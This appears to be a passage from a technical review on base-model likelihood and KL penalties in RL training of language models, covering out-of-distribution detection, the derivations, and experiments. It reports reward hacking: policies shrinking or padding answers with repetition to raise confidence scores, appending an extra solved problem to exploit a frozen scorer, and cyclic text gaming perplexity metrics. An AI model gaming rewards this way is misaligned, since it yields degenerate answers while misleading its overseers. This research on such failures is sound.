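Glow and variational autoencoders, two kinds of image model, usually build their images from a distribution with a single peak. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) trained both on pictures of trousers and sneakers, first with a single-peaked distribution and then with one that had a peak for each kind of picture. With two peaks, both models gave handwritten digits a lower likelihood. The digits' negative log-likelihood rose from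 1,372 to 2,680 under Glow and from 1,648 to 2,822 under the autoencoder.

The mismatch in the number of peaks can't be the whole explanation, though. Models with a single peak still gave the digits unexpectedly high likelihood when trained only on images of trousers or only on images of sneakers.

There is also a more general argument for model error. If no image could be both a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number, a perfect model of the photographs would give every house number a density of zero. Real models don't, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem. Le Lan and Dinh are skeptical of the premise that the two sets can't overlap in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020), because even slight random noise added to either set would make its density positive everywhere.

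The premise is even weaker for base language models, because the web text they learn from already contains boilerplate and broken pages.

### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density is a poor guide to what is unusual, even with a perfect model, because it depends on how people choose to describe the data. For example, if a machine draws squares with every side length between 0 and 1 equally likely, all the squares have the same density when described by side length. When the same squares are described by area a, the density is 1/(2√a), so a square with sides of 0.1 has nine times the density of one with sides of 0.9.

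Density falls where a new scale spreads values apart and rises where it packs them together. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable reversible change of coordinates can give continuous data almost any pattern of densities, including one that reverses the original ranking. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. A test for typicality has the same problem because it uses the same densities.

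Text does not have this problem, because token sequences are discrete and each one has an actual probability. Relabeling the sequences would not change those probabilities, so problems with text likelihood need another explanation.

But Le Lan and Dinh point out that discrete data involve a similar choice about what to count as the same outcome. Deciding how to split text into tokens is one such choice. In the earlier example of a model that occasionally refuses a request, the refusal is the mode only because each helpful wording counts as a separate outcome. A likelihood penalty is normally computed this way too, with each wording treated separately.

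### Perplexity as a detector for text

Tests on text have given mixed results. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarize BBC articles and then gave it text from other sources. They judged whether an article was unfamiliar by the perplexity of the model's summary, not of the article itself.

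This worked fairly well for very different sources, with an AUROC of 90.9% for Reddit stories and 85.1% for chat dialogues. For CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the AUROC was only 42.4%, because summaries of these articles tended to have lower perplexity than summaries of new BBC articles. A common failure was summarizing a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A fixed sentence like this could easily have low perplexity, though Ren and colleagues do not report how much such sentences affected the result.

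*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) repeated the summarization test and got 41.7% for the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. But its English–French translation results differed sharply from the earlier ones, even though both teams trained the same type of model on the same dataset.

| Unfamiliar source | AUROC, Ren and colleagues | AUROC, Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology | 34.3% | 91.3% |
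| Subtitles | 35.9% | 91.3% |
| Medical text | 36.3% | 73.1% |
| Law | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| Koran | 65.7% | 71.8% |

Ren and colleagues trained for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000, and the two teams used different optimizers. These differences may explain the gap, but neither set of results isolates the cause. Whatever the cause, a good AUROC for one model is weak evidence about another.

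Hofmann and colleagues found that perplexity did better on translation than on summarization. They suggest this is because the source sentence tightly restricts what a translation can say, so high perplexity is more likely to mean that the model is handling the input poorly. A good summary can take many forms, so its perplexity may be high even when the article is familiar.

They also ran a test closer to how a penalty uses likelihood. They measured the perplexity of existing text under a base model, Pythia-160M, and treated its training corpus, the Pile, as the familiar source. The last column shows how much unfamiliar text would pass a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar text.

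| Unfamiliar source | AUROC | Unfamiliar text accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 99.2% | 2.9% |
| Articles about long COVID | 89.5% | 68.6% |
| Clinical records | 85.9% | 65.2% |
| 4chan | 65.1% | 72.7% |
| Companies' annual reports | 48.3% | 86.9% |

Perplexity was almost perfect at identifying Twitter text as unfamiliar, but slightly worse than chance for annual reports. Those reports contain a lot of standard wording, which may make them easy for the model to predict. The Pile is also very broad, so some of the supposedly unfamiliar text may resemble parts of it.

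Perplexity still helped distinguish unfamiliar text from familiar text, with an average AUROC of 77.6%. Three established detectors based on the model's internal representations averaged between 65% and 69%, and the new detector that Hofmann and colleagues proposed averaged 86.7%. Despite perplexity's respectable average AUROC, its threshold accepted 59% of the unfamiliar text on average.

### Fixed test data and a policy that searches

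In all these tests, the researchers chose the unfamiliar data without looking for examples that the model would give high likelihood. Twitter users, for instance, did not write their posts to have low perplexity under Pythia. But training keeps changing a policy's outputs in whatever direction raises its score, and a likelihood penalty makes low surprisal part of that score.

Suppose one unfamiliar answer in 10,000 is both highly predictable and overrated by the reward model. A test set of 1,000 unfamiliar answers would have about a 90% chance of containing none, and a single one would barely change the AUROC. A training run that sampled a million unfamiliar answers would produce about 100 such answers. Each would receive a high score, so training would make similar answers more common, and they could come to dominate the policy's output.

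For the same reason, the absence of house numbers from the CIFAR-10 model's own samples offers little reassurance. A policy rewarded for likelihood need not produce outputs close to those samples.

An empty answer has low surprisal but would probably get a poor reward, so the penalty alone may not make the policy choose it. The main danger is predictable text that the reward model overrates. None of the fixed tests included a reward model, so they didn't measure how common such text is.

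The direction of the search also affects which test results are relevant. The AUROC of 99.2% for Twitter suggests that a penalty would discourage a policy from writing like Twitter users, but it doesn't measure how well likelihood detects loops or stock replies, which the penalty would encourage. Hofmann and colleagues caution that good results on particular datasets may not indicate a general ability to detect unfamiliar text, because so many plausible inputs remain untested. A more informative test set for a likelihood penalty would include answers from policies trained against that penalty, since that training has already searched for its weaknesses.

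## What different likelihood penalties reward

Loops, templates and empty answers can all be highly probable, but whether a penalty encourages them depends on its form. One simple way to compare penalties is to find the policy that would score best under each if training worked perfectly. Let π be the policy, p the base model, r(y) the reward for an output y, β the weight of the penalty, and E the average over outputs drawn from π.

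| Penalty | What training maximizes |
|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | E[r(y)] + β E[log p(y)] |
| Surprisal threshold τ | E[r(y)] − β E[max(0, −log p(y) − τ)] |
| KL | E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖p) |

### Raw likelihood and thresholds

With a raw likelihood term, every output has a fixed score, r(y) + β log p(y), and training maximizes the policy's average score. An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so the best policy always gives the highest-scoring output. (If several outputs tie, any mixture of them does equally well.) When all rewards are equal, that output is the mode, the language model's most likely output. Changing β can change which output scores highest, but nothing in the objective rewards variety.

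A threshold penalty reduces the reward only for outputs with surprisal above τ. Replacing an ordinary answer with a more predictable one therefore doesn't change the penalty if both are below τ. But every highly probable output also goes unpenalized, including loops and templates, so only the reward model can discourage them. Each output still has a fixed score, so this objective doesn't reward variety either.

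### The KL penalty and entropy

A KL penalty also depends on the policy's own log-probabilities:

KL(π‖p) = E[log π(y)] − E[log p(y)]

Since the policy's entropy H(π) equals −E[log π(y)],

−KL(π‖p) = E[log p(y)] + H(π)

A KL penalty is therefore the raw likelihood term plus a bonus for variety, βH(π), where H(π) is the policy's entropy. If the policy always gives the same answer, its entropy is zero and the two objectives are equal.

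The average surprisal of the policy's outputs under the base model, called the cross-entropy, equals H(π) + KL(π‖p), the policy's entropy plus its KL divergence from the base model. A policy can therefore lower its cross-entropy by becoming less varied as well as by becoming more like the base model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem applied the same identity to image models.

*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) describes the same problem in the evaluation of diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole text over several passes. The exact likelihoods of these models are generally impractical to compute, so researchers often measure the perplexity of their samples under a fixed model such as GPT-2. A generator that always produces the fixed model's mode, its single most likely text, gets the best possible score and beats even a perfect copy of the fixed model.

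To find the best policy under a KL penalty, consider moving a little probability from one output to another. Some such move would improve the objective unless

r(y) − β log(π(y)/p(y))

has the same value for every output. Solving for π gives the formula already used to explain the results of Tan and colleagues, here without logarithms:

π*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes the result as the base policy tilted by the reward. If all rewards are equal, there is no tilt and the best policy is the base model itself.

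### A template and a million good answers

Suppose the base model splits a probability of 0.9 equally among a million good answers. One stock template has a probability of 0.001, and many other poor answers, each much less likely than the template, share the rest. Good answers earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0.

At β = 0.2, the raw scores are

good answer: 1 + 0.2 × log(9 × 10⁻⁷) = −1.78

template: 0 + 0.2 × log(0.001) = −1.38

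The template wins, so the best policy under the raw term would give it every time. Under the KL penalty, the template's probability in the best policy is

0.001 / (0.9 × e⁵ + 0.1) ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻⁶

and the good answers together have more than 99.9%.

The entropy bonus accounts for the difference. A policy that spreads its outputs evenly over the million good answers has an entropy of 13.8 nats. At this β, that adds 2.76 to its score, raising it from −1.78 to 0.98. A policy that always gives the template has zero entropy, so its score stays at −1.38.

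| β | Raw score, good answer | Raw score, template | Template's share under the KL optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.35 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.1 | −0.39 | −0.69 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.2 | −1.78 | −1.38 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | −5.96 | −3.45 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | −12.92 | −6.91 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

The raw preference flips at β ≈ 0.143, where the template's advantage of 7.01 nats exactly cancels its disadvantage of 1 in reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the same kind of condition determines when two outputs are equally probable under the KL optimum:

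r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β [log p(y₁) − log p(y₂)]

In one of their simulations, two good outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. The formula predicts that the preferred output changes at β ≈ 0.132, and in the simulation it changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

In the template example, the KL optimum at β = 0.2 makes the template about 7.5 times as probable as any single good answer. The template is the mode of that policy, though users would see it only about once in 134,000 answers. The answer that maximizes the raw objective is always the mode of the KL optimum, because log π*(y) is the raw score divided by β, plus a constant. But a policy trained with the KL penalty samples from the whole distribution.

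A threshold gives good results here if it is high enough. The good answers have a surprisal of 13.9 nats and the template 6.9, so a threshold of 15 leaves them all unpenalized and their ranking depends only on the reward. A threshold of 10 lowers each good answer's score by 0.78, but they still score higher than the template. With a threshold below about 8.9, the template scores higher again.

Does a KL penalty by itself raise the share of degenerate text? For any class of outputs D, the formula for π* gives

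π*(D) = p(D) × (average of exp(r/β) within D) / (average of exp(r/β) overall)

with both averages taken under the base model. The share of degenerate text exceeds its share under the base model only if the reward favors it, on this exponential scale. A stronger KL penalty can bring back some of the degenerate text that the reward would have removed, as the table shows, but the template's share never rises above its original 0.1%.

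### How the problem can return

A KL penalty stops protecting the policy if the reward model overrates degenerate text. Suppose the template's reward is wrong. At β = 0.2, a reward of 1.5 gives it 1.3% of the KL optimum, and a reward of 2 gives it 14%. It overtakes all the good answers combined once its reward exceeds theirs by

β × log(0.9/0.001) ≈ 6.8β

or 1.36 at this β. At β = 0.02, a lead of 0.14 is enough. An overrated output with a base probability of 10⁻²⁰ would need a lead of about 46β, nearly seven times as large. A KL penalty therefore tolerates much larger reward errors on improbable text than on a template the base model already finds fairly likely.

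Trouble can also return if designers shrink the entropy term. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the entropy a separate weight, α, while β remains the weight on log-likelihood. The optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ p(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)

Setting α = β gives the ordinary KL penalty, and as α falls toward zero the policy approaches the raw optimum. In the template example with β = 0.2, the template's share is about 0.006% at α = 0.1, 0.3% at α = 0.05, 40% at α = 0.03 and 99.8% at α = 0.02. Reducing the entropy term moderately does little harm here, but reducing it much further makes the policy produce the template almost every time.

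Slocum and colleagues use the extra weight in the opposite direction, raising α to make outputs more varied. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) derives a similar optimum, in which p is raised to a power below one, and shows that this policy has at least as much entropy as the standard RLHF optimum.

Errors in estimating the KL penalty are harder to notice. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt, usually drawn from a slightly older copy of the policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's estimate of the KL penalty doesn't correct for the use of this older copy. Each token's term should be multiplied by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its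 probability under the older copy. Without that weight, training generally does not follow the gradient of the intended objective, so the formula for π* may not describe the resulting policy. Omitting the weight doesn't specifically favor probable text, though, and could shift training either toward or away from it.

Reranking can reintroduce the raw objective even when no model is trained on it. Suppose a system draws N answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest r(y) + β log p(y). In the example at β = 0.2, it returns the template whenever the template is among the N answers. The chance of this is 0.1% for a single sample, 9.5% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 1,000. The reranker scores each answer separately, so the number of good answers doesn't raise their scores.

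### Total and average likelihood

Adding a token never raises a text's total log-likelihood, so rewarding the total favors short outputs. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves this in a toy setting where a policy either ends its answer or continues at each step, and its reward is only the log-probability of its choices under a fixed model. If ending is the most probable choice, continuing can only lower the total, so the best policy stops immediately.

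The end-of-text token is rarely the most probable first token, but a penalty on total surprisal can still favor stopping early. At 1.5 nats per token, a 50-token answer has 75 nats of surprisal and a 200-token answer has 300. If the penalty is β = 0.01 times total surprisal, the longer answer needs more than 2.25 extra reward to score higher.

Dividing by length removes this bias but rewards repetition, because any added token that is more predictable than the answer's average so far improves the score. The earlier calculation for a looping sentence is an example.

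| Answer | Tokens | Total surprisal (nats) | Average (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 50 | 75 | 1.50 |
| Full answer | 200 | 300 | 1.50 |
| Short answer, then 150 repeated tokens at 0.05 nats each | 200 | 82.5 | 0.41 |

A penalty on total negative log-likelihood discourages the full answer but adds little for the repetition. If the penalty uses the average per token instead, the short and full answers are treated alike, but the repetition is rewarded.

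Franca and Tong show how easily repetitive text can achieve a high average likelihood. One of their generators needs no training and always produces the same sequence, cycling through the most common tokens in a corpus in order of frequency. On LM1B, a set of news sentences, a 64-token cycle had a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text. On a set of web pages, a 400-token cycle scored 19.6, slightly better than a diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters (20.7) but worse than real text (17.1).

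Length matters less when the policy doesn't write the text being scored, because it can't improve its score by shortening or padding that text. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies rewards based on the probability of a fixed reference answer after the model's reasoning. Summing the answer's token log-probabilities gives longer answers rewards of larger magnitude, and averaging corrects for this.

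A KL penalty does not automatically favor short or predictable text, because it is zero on average for tokens where the policy matches the base model. But if the policy differs from the base model throughout an answer, the penalties on each token add up. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that work on reasoning often applies the KL penalty directly in the training loss, instead of subtracting it from the reward, to avoid penalizing long responses.

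### The dispute over KL penalties and diversity

Researchers disagree about whether training with a KL penalty makes outputs less varied. The dispute is relevant to how well the entropy bonus works in practice. A policy can lose variety without becoming degenerate, for example by always giving the same excellent answer.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give an influential defense of the penalty in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They observe that a policy trained on reward alone should end up giving only the highest-scoring output, even if the reward is perfect. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy is a Bayesian update with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In their view, this explains why such training can preserve the base model's fluency and diversity.

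Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer to another, and the base model gives both the same probability. A reward model fitted to these preferences gives the popular answer a reward log 4 higher than the other's. If the KL penalty has weight β, the optimal policy favors the popular answer by 4^(1/β) to 1, which is about a million to one at β = 0.1. At β = 1, the odds would match the 80–20 split in preferences.

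By the same formula, a stronger KL penalty would preserve more variety, and removing the penalty would leave only the popular answer. Slocum and colleagues object that raising β, the penalty's weight, to protect variety also ties the policy more closely to the base model's preferences, so they want separate weights for the two effects.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue more broadly that standard settings have a narrow optimum "by construction". At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two outputs that were equally likely under the base model about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. If two correct answers earn equal rewards, one that was 15 times as likely as the other under the base model remains 15 times as likely, even if β is lowered.

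With a KL penalty, the exact optimum gives some probability to every output the base model could produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty therefore prevents collapse, but a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is zero in practice.

Much of this disagreement comes from different standards of comparison. As Korbak and colleagues say, the KL optimum is more varied than the result of maximizing reward alone. But with a small β and unequal rewards, it can be far narrower than the base model. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, that every high-reward output should have a high probability. By that standard, a policy could count as collapsed even if it exactly preserved the base model's variety among correct answers.

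Training may not reach the optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the base model with its incorrect answers removed and the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. But a real model may be unable to represent that distribution, in which case training has to select among imperfect approximations.

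He illustrates this with five outputs, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and nearly preserves the base model's proportions among the correct outputs. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of the probability on a single output. When β is below about 0.06 (from his figures), the KL objective favors the second policy because its higher accuracy outweighs the loss of variety.

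In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) found that the training method affected variety even when the target stayed the same. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in the Lean proof assistant. The target was the base model with its incorrect answers removed, and they varied how training measured the distance to it. Standard KL-penalized training minimizes reverse KL, which mainly penalizes a policy for producing outputs that are improbable under the target. Forward KL penalizes it for giving too little probability to outputs the target contains. Methods closer to reverse KL were more likely to succeed in one attempt, while those closer to forward KL solved more theorems when given 256 attempts.

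GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this kind of explanation. They argue that reverse KL ignores parts of its target only when the model is too inflexible to match it, and that with a flexible enough model, forward and reverse KL lead to the same target. Nobody has shown that large language models are this flexible, and the Lean results suggest that, after realistic amounts of training, they may not be.

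Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, point instead to the way policies learn from reward. In a simplified model of training, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at a rate of

πᵢaᵢ − πⱼaⱼ

where the advantage a is an outcome's reward minus the policy's average reward. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains faster, so a small initial lead grows. They say a KL penalty merely opposes this pressure.

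The claim that collapse is inevitable is too strong for training with a KL penalty, because the equation describes the effect of reward without the penalty. With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage of a correct answer also equals the share of answers that are still wrong, so the leading answer pulls ahead more slowly as the policy improves. Collapse may still matter in practice. On a grid with four equally good regions, a policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one, even with an entropy bonus. Dividing each reward by how often the policy produced that outcome restored all four.

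An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues also suggests that the optimum is only part of the explanation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, the optimum would have kept the base model's ratio between the two numbers. But across several values of β, all but one of the runs with this penalty ended up producing only one number, usually 1, to which the base model gave a higher probability. The runs that produced only 2 did not reach the optimum, and neither did those that produced only 1, unless the base model almost never produced 2.

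Tests on harder tasks show the limits of changing only the KL weight, β. Huang and colleagues continued training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the checkpoint where its validation score had peaked. Values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline, while a value of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. Raising β greatly reduced the reverse KL from the starting checkpoint but lowered the forward KL much less, which suggests the policy was still neglecting some of that checkpoint's solutions. A narrow policy can have a small reverse KL if it stays within outputs to which the reference model assigns high probability.

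Removing the KL penalty may not improve results. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling without the penalty, and that adding it preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, agree that reverse KL suppresses rare correct answers, but report that dropping it encourages reward hacking.

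A forward KL penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't guarantee variety either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that if the best strategy leads all others by at least Δ in reward, and the penalty has weight β, the others together receive at most β/Δ times their share under the base model. With β = 0.01 and Δ = 0.5, they keep at most 2% of that share.

Some of the lost variety may have causes other than the KL penalty. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some families of models lose the most diversity during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and fine-tuning can also leave a model too varied. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) attributes falling entropy in long training runs to accumulated variance, which gradually degrades the distribution that training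 aims for. Separating these causes would require comparing each trained policy with the exact optimum for its reward and β, which is easy for a choice between 1 and 2 but very hard for essays or proofs.

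## Experiments that used likelihood or confidence as a score

A direct test of a likelihood penalty would train a policy on a learned reward plus the log-likelihood of its answers under a fixed base model. The closest experiment is the formatting run by Yoon and colleagues, in which a likelihood bonus made answers long and repetitive. However, a program computed the other reward, and the fixed scorer was an instruction-trained model rather than a base model. Most related training studies instead reward a policy for its own confidence, which changes during training, and usually use no other reward.

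| Kind of experiment | Model that supplies the probabilities | Other reward |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence training | The policy, which keeps changing | Usually none |
| Training against a frozen scorer | A fixed copy of the starting model | None, or a program's check |
| Automatic quality scores | A separate fixed model | No training takes place |
| Direct preference training | The policy, which keeps changing | Preferences between pairs of answers |

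Confidence training scores a policy's answers by their log-likelihood under the policy itself, whereas a likelihood penalty uses their log-likelihood under a fixed base model. If the policy starts as the base model, the two scores are the same at first and push it in the same direction, but they separate as the policy changes. A policy's average log-likelihood under itself is minus its entropy, so it can earn the maximum score by always giving the same answer, whatever that answer is. Under the base model, it earns the maximum only if that answer is the base model's most likely one. Confidence training is therefore better evidence about how a likelihood penalty acts early in training than about where it finally leads.

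### Length collapse and repetition collapse

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards that don't require correct answers. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are rewards that a program can check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with each reward.

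| Reward | How it scores an answer | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Product of the token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | Mean log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetition |
| Negative token entropy | Minus the mean entropy of the next-token distributions | Repetition |
| Self-certainty | Mean distance of the next-token distributions from uniform | Gradual decline |
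| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common among several attempts, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |

In length collapse, a policy raises its score by writing less and less. In repetition collapse, it pads its answers with repeated, highly probable tokens. These failures match the earlier arithmetic on total and average surprisal, respectively.

Majority voting scores only the final answer, so predictable wording earns no reward. On three sets of contest problems, training with majority voting at first matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the attempts increasingly agreed with one another while accuracy fell. He et al. tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, number of attempts and KL penalty, but performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even a run that combined the most stable settings collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes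 through the data. They conclude that the limit is fundamental, which is a strong claim to base on such small models.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, found that both rewards also failed with a different generation of Qwen models. When they rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for the total log-probability of its answers, the answers rapidly became shorter and less accurate. When they rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the average, its answers grew too long and training became unstable. The models differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, but each result agrees with the corresponding run by He and colleagues.

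A negative-entropy reward caused the most visible failure. After a few updates, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered every prompt with the same repeated character. It had often repeated itself before training, so the reward could amplify this repetition from the start. The 3-billion-parameter model did not collapse early. Its accuracy with the entropy reward peaked at about the same level as with self-certainty, then fell steadily over two passes through the data as its answers grew longer.

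### Shrinking answers to programming problems

Confidence rewards can shorten answers even when they are averaged over tokens. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. They compared four such rewards with a reward for passing the problems' tests. By step 100, average answer length had fallen from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 with the confidence rewards, compared with about 5,300 with the test-based reward.

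The answers became more repetitive as well as shorter. Their repetition ratio rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030, compared with 0.002 under the test-based reward. The answers may have shrunk partly because they started close to the limit of 8,192 tokens, which left little room for padding. A long chain of reasoning also contains many uncertain steps, and a policy can raise its average confidence by skipping them.

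Accuracy rose at first, then stalled or fell. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, accuracy under the entropy reward peaked at 16.6% at step 30, slightly above the 15.4% that the test-based reward reached at step 100. Accuracy did not keep improving under any of the four confidence rewards, and under self-certainty it had dropped to 9.3% by step 200. The runs had no KL penalty by default, so the results show the effect of rewarding confidence without that restraint.

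After training on self-certainty, the policy was more confident in both correct and incorrect programs, so its confidence separated the two less well than that of the policy trained on test results. Zhao and colleagues had found the reverse in mathematics, where confidence separated correct from incorrect answers best in the policy trained on self-certainty. The task or the amount of training may explain the difference. In either case, a confidence score that works at the start of training can become less useful as the policy optimizes it.

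### Training against a frozen scorer

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the scorer changes with the policy. The current policy computed the self-certainty scores in one run, and a fixed copy of the base model computed them in the other, as it would for a likelihood penalty.

The run with the fixed scorer failed at around step 100. The policy had learned to answer the question and then add another problem with its solution. Answers suddenly became much longer, and accuracy collapsed. The added text was presumably easy for the base model to predict, so it raised the average. It resembles the repeated tokens in the earlier example of averaging, but it is coherent, so a filter for repetition could miss it.

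The run with the changing scorer remained stable, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation. Other results suggest this protection is partial. When they moved to a 7-billion-parameter model, training with the changing scorer collapsed almost immediately, and the model increasingly went on to an unrelated problem after solving the assigned one. They had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more answers per problem. Self-certainty from a changing policy also eventually failed in the longer runs on mathematics and code.

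The frozen-scorer run is still an imperfect test of a likelihood penalty, because self-certainty depends on the whole next-token distribution at each position, while likelihood depends on the probability of the token the policy chose. The run also had no other reward that would have penalized the appended problem.

In another experiment, they added a second reward, giving equal weight to the policy's own self-certainty and the correctness of its answers. Accuracy was 1.9 percentage points lower on GSM8K than with correctness alone, and 0.4 points lower on MATH500, a harder set of mathematics problems. The losses were small, but the confidence term did not help when a reliable reward was available. This experiment had no fixed scorer, whereas Yoon and colleagues' formatting run had both a fixed scorer and a second reward. The argument for a penalty concerns a fixed base model's likelihood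 combined with a reward model of human preferences, and none of these experiments tested that combination.

### Generative perplexity and other automatic scores

Researchers grade diffusion language models by generative perplexity, the perplexity of the models' samples under a fixed scoring model, where lower is meant to be better. It uses the same average log-likelihood as a length-normalized penalty, so bad text that scores well on one should also score well on the other when the scoring model is the same.

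The 400-token cycle of Franca and Tong scored 19.6, nearly the same as real text. An ordinary autoregressive model scored worse, at 35.3, but had the best average rank of all the generators on six measures that compare samples with real text.

A common safeguard is to report the entropy of the words within each sample, which is low when a few words dominate. The cycle passes this check because it uses 400 different tokens equally often, giving it an entropy of 5.93 nats, compared with 5.48 for real text. Having language models judge the text directly worked better. Three of the four judges ranked the cycle and three similar hand-built generators below every trained model.

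Franca and Tong found a milder version of the problem in trained models. When two diffusion models used more sampling steps, their generative perplexity fell, but their text became less like real text. One model's samples became more alike, and the other's individual samples became more repetitive. This happened even though neither model had been trained to lower generative perplexity.

Even small changes in the variety of generated text can make perplexity comparisons misleading. The logarithm of generative perplexity is the cross-entropy per token, which is the sum of the generator's entropy and its KL divergence from the scoring model. If the entropy falls by 0.3 nats per token and the divergence stays the same, perplexity drops by 26%. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) compares three diffusion models. Changing their temperatures between 0.875 and 1.0 reversed the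 ranking, although none of the settings produced obviously degenerate text. Pynadath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at matched entropy.

Adding a few predictable words to good text has a similar effect. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took Wikipedia paragraphs of up to 256 tokens and appended copies of each paragraph's last four tokens. The table shows the resulting perplexity under GPT-2 large.

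| Copies added | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21.8 |
| 10 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 10.7 |
| 30 | 8.1 |

Nearly all of the final drop comes from averaging the paragraph's surprisal over more tokens. A 250-token paragraph with a perplexity of 21.8 has a total surprisal of about 770 nats. Thirty copies add 120 tokens, and if they added no surprisal, the perplexity would fall to about 8.0.

The problem also affects likelihoods computed from a source text, which are closer to a penalty that scores an answer given its prompt. BARTScore grades a translation or summary by its average log-probability under the model BART, given the source or a human reference. Appending 30 copies improved most versions of this score. In summarization, the version that conditions on the article also gave a better score to the whole article, submitted as its own summary, than to a human-written summary (−0.37 compared with −1.38).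 Using the total log-probability instead of the average reversed the result (−166 for the article and −83 for the summary), but a total also favors summaries that are too short.

In the same tests, random sequences of common phrases could score better than real text. Sequences of the ten most common four-token phrases had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 25.6 for real paragraphs (lower is better). The advantage shrank as the pool of phrases grew, but sequences drawn from the 100 most common phrases still scored 18.2. Models also gave better scores to text from closely related models. For example, GPT-2 small scored the output of a fine-tuned copy of itself better than the output of a fine-tuned GPT-2 large.

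These scores come mostly from GPT-2 and other old models. A stronger model might assign lower probability to a random sequence of phrases, but it would be less likely to penalize the repeated ending, since repetition raises token probabilities at least as much in larger models.

### Preferred answers in direct preference training

Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of answers. DPO widens the gap between the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected answers, each measured relative to the starting model. Both likelihoods can fall as long as the gap grows. To prevent this, some developers, including those of Llama 3.1, add a term that rewards high likelihood for the preferred answer.

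*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) found that giving preferred text a higher likelihood does not necessarily make the policy better, even though people, or a model standing in for them, chose that text. The researchers trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods, with six settings for each. A reward model then compared the policies' answers to 433 prompts with those of other assistants.

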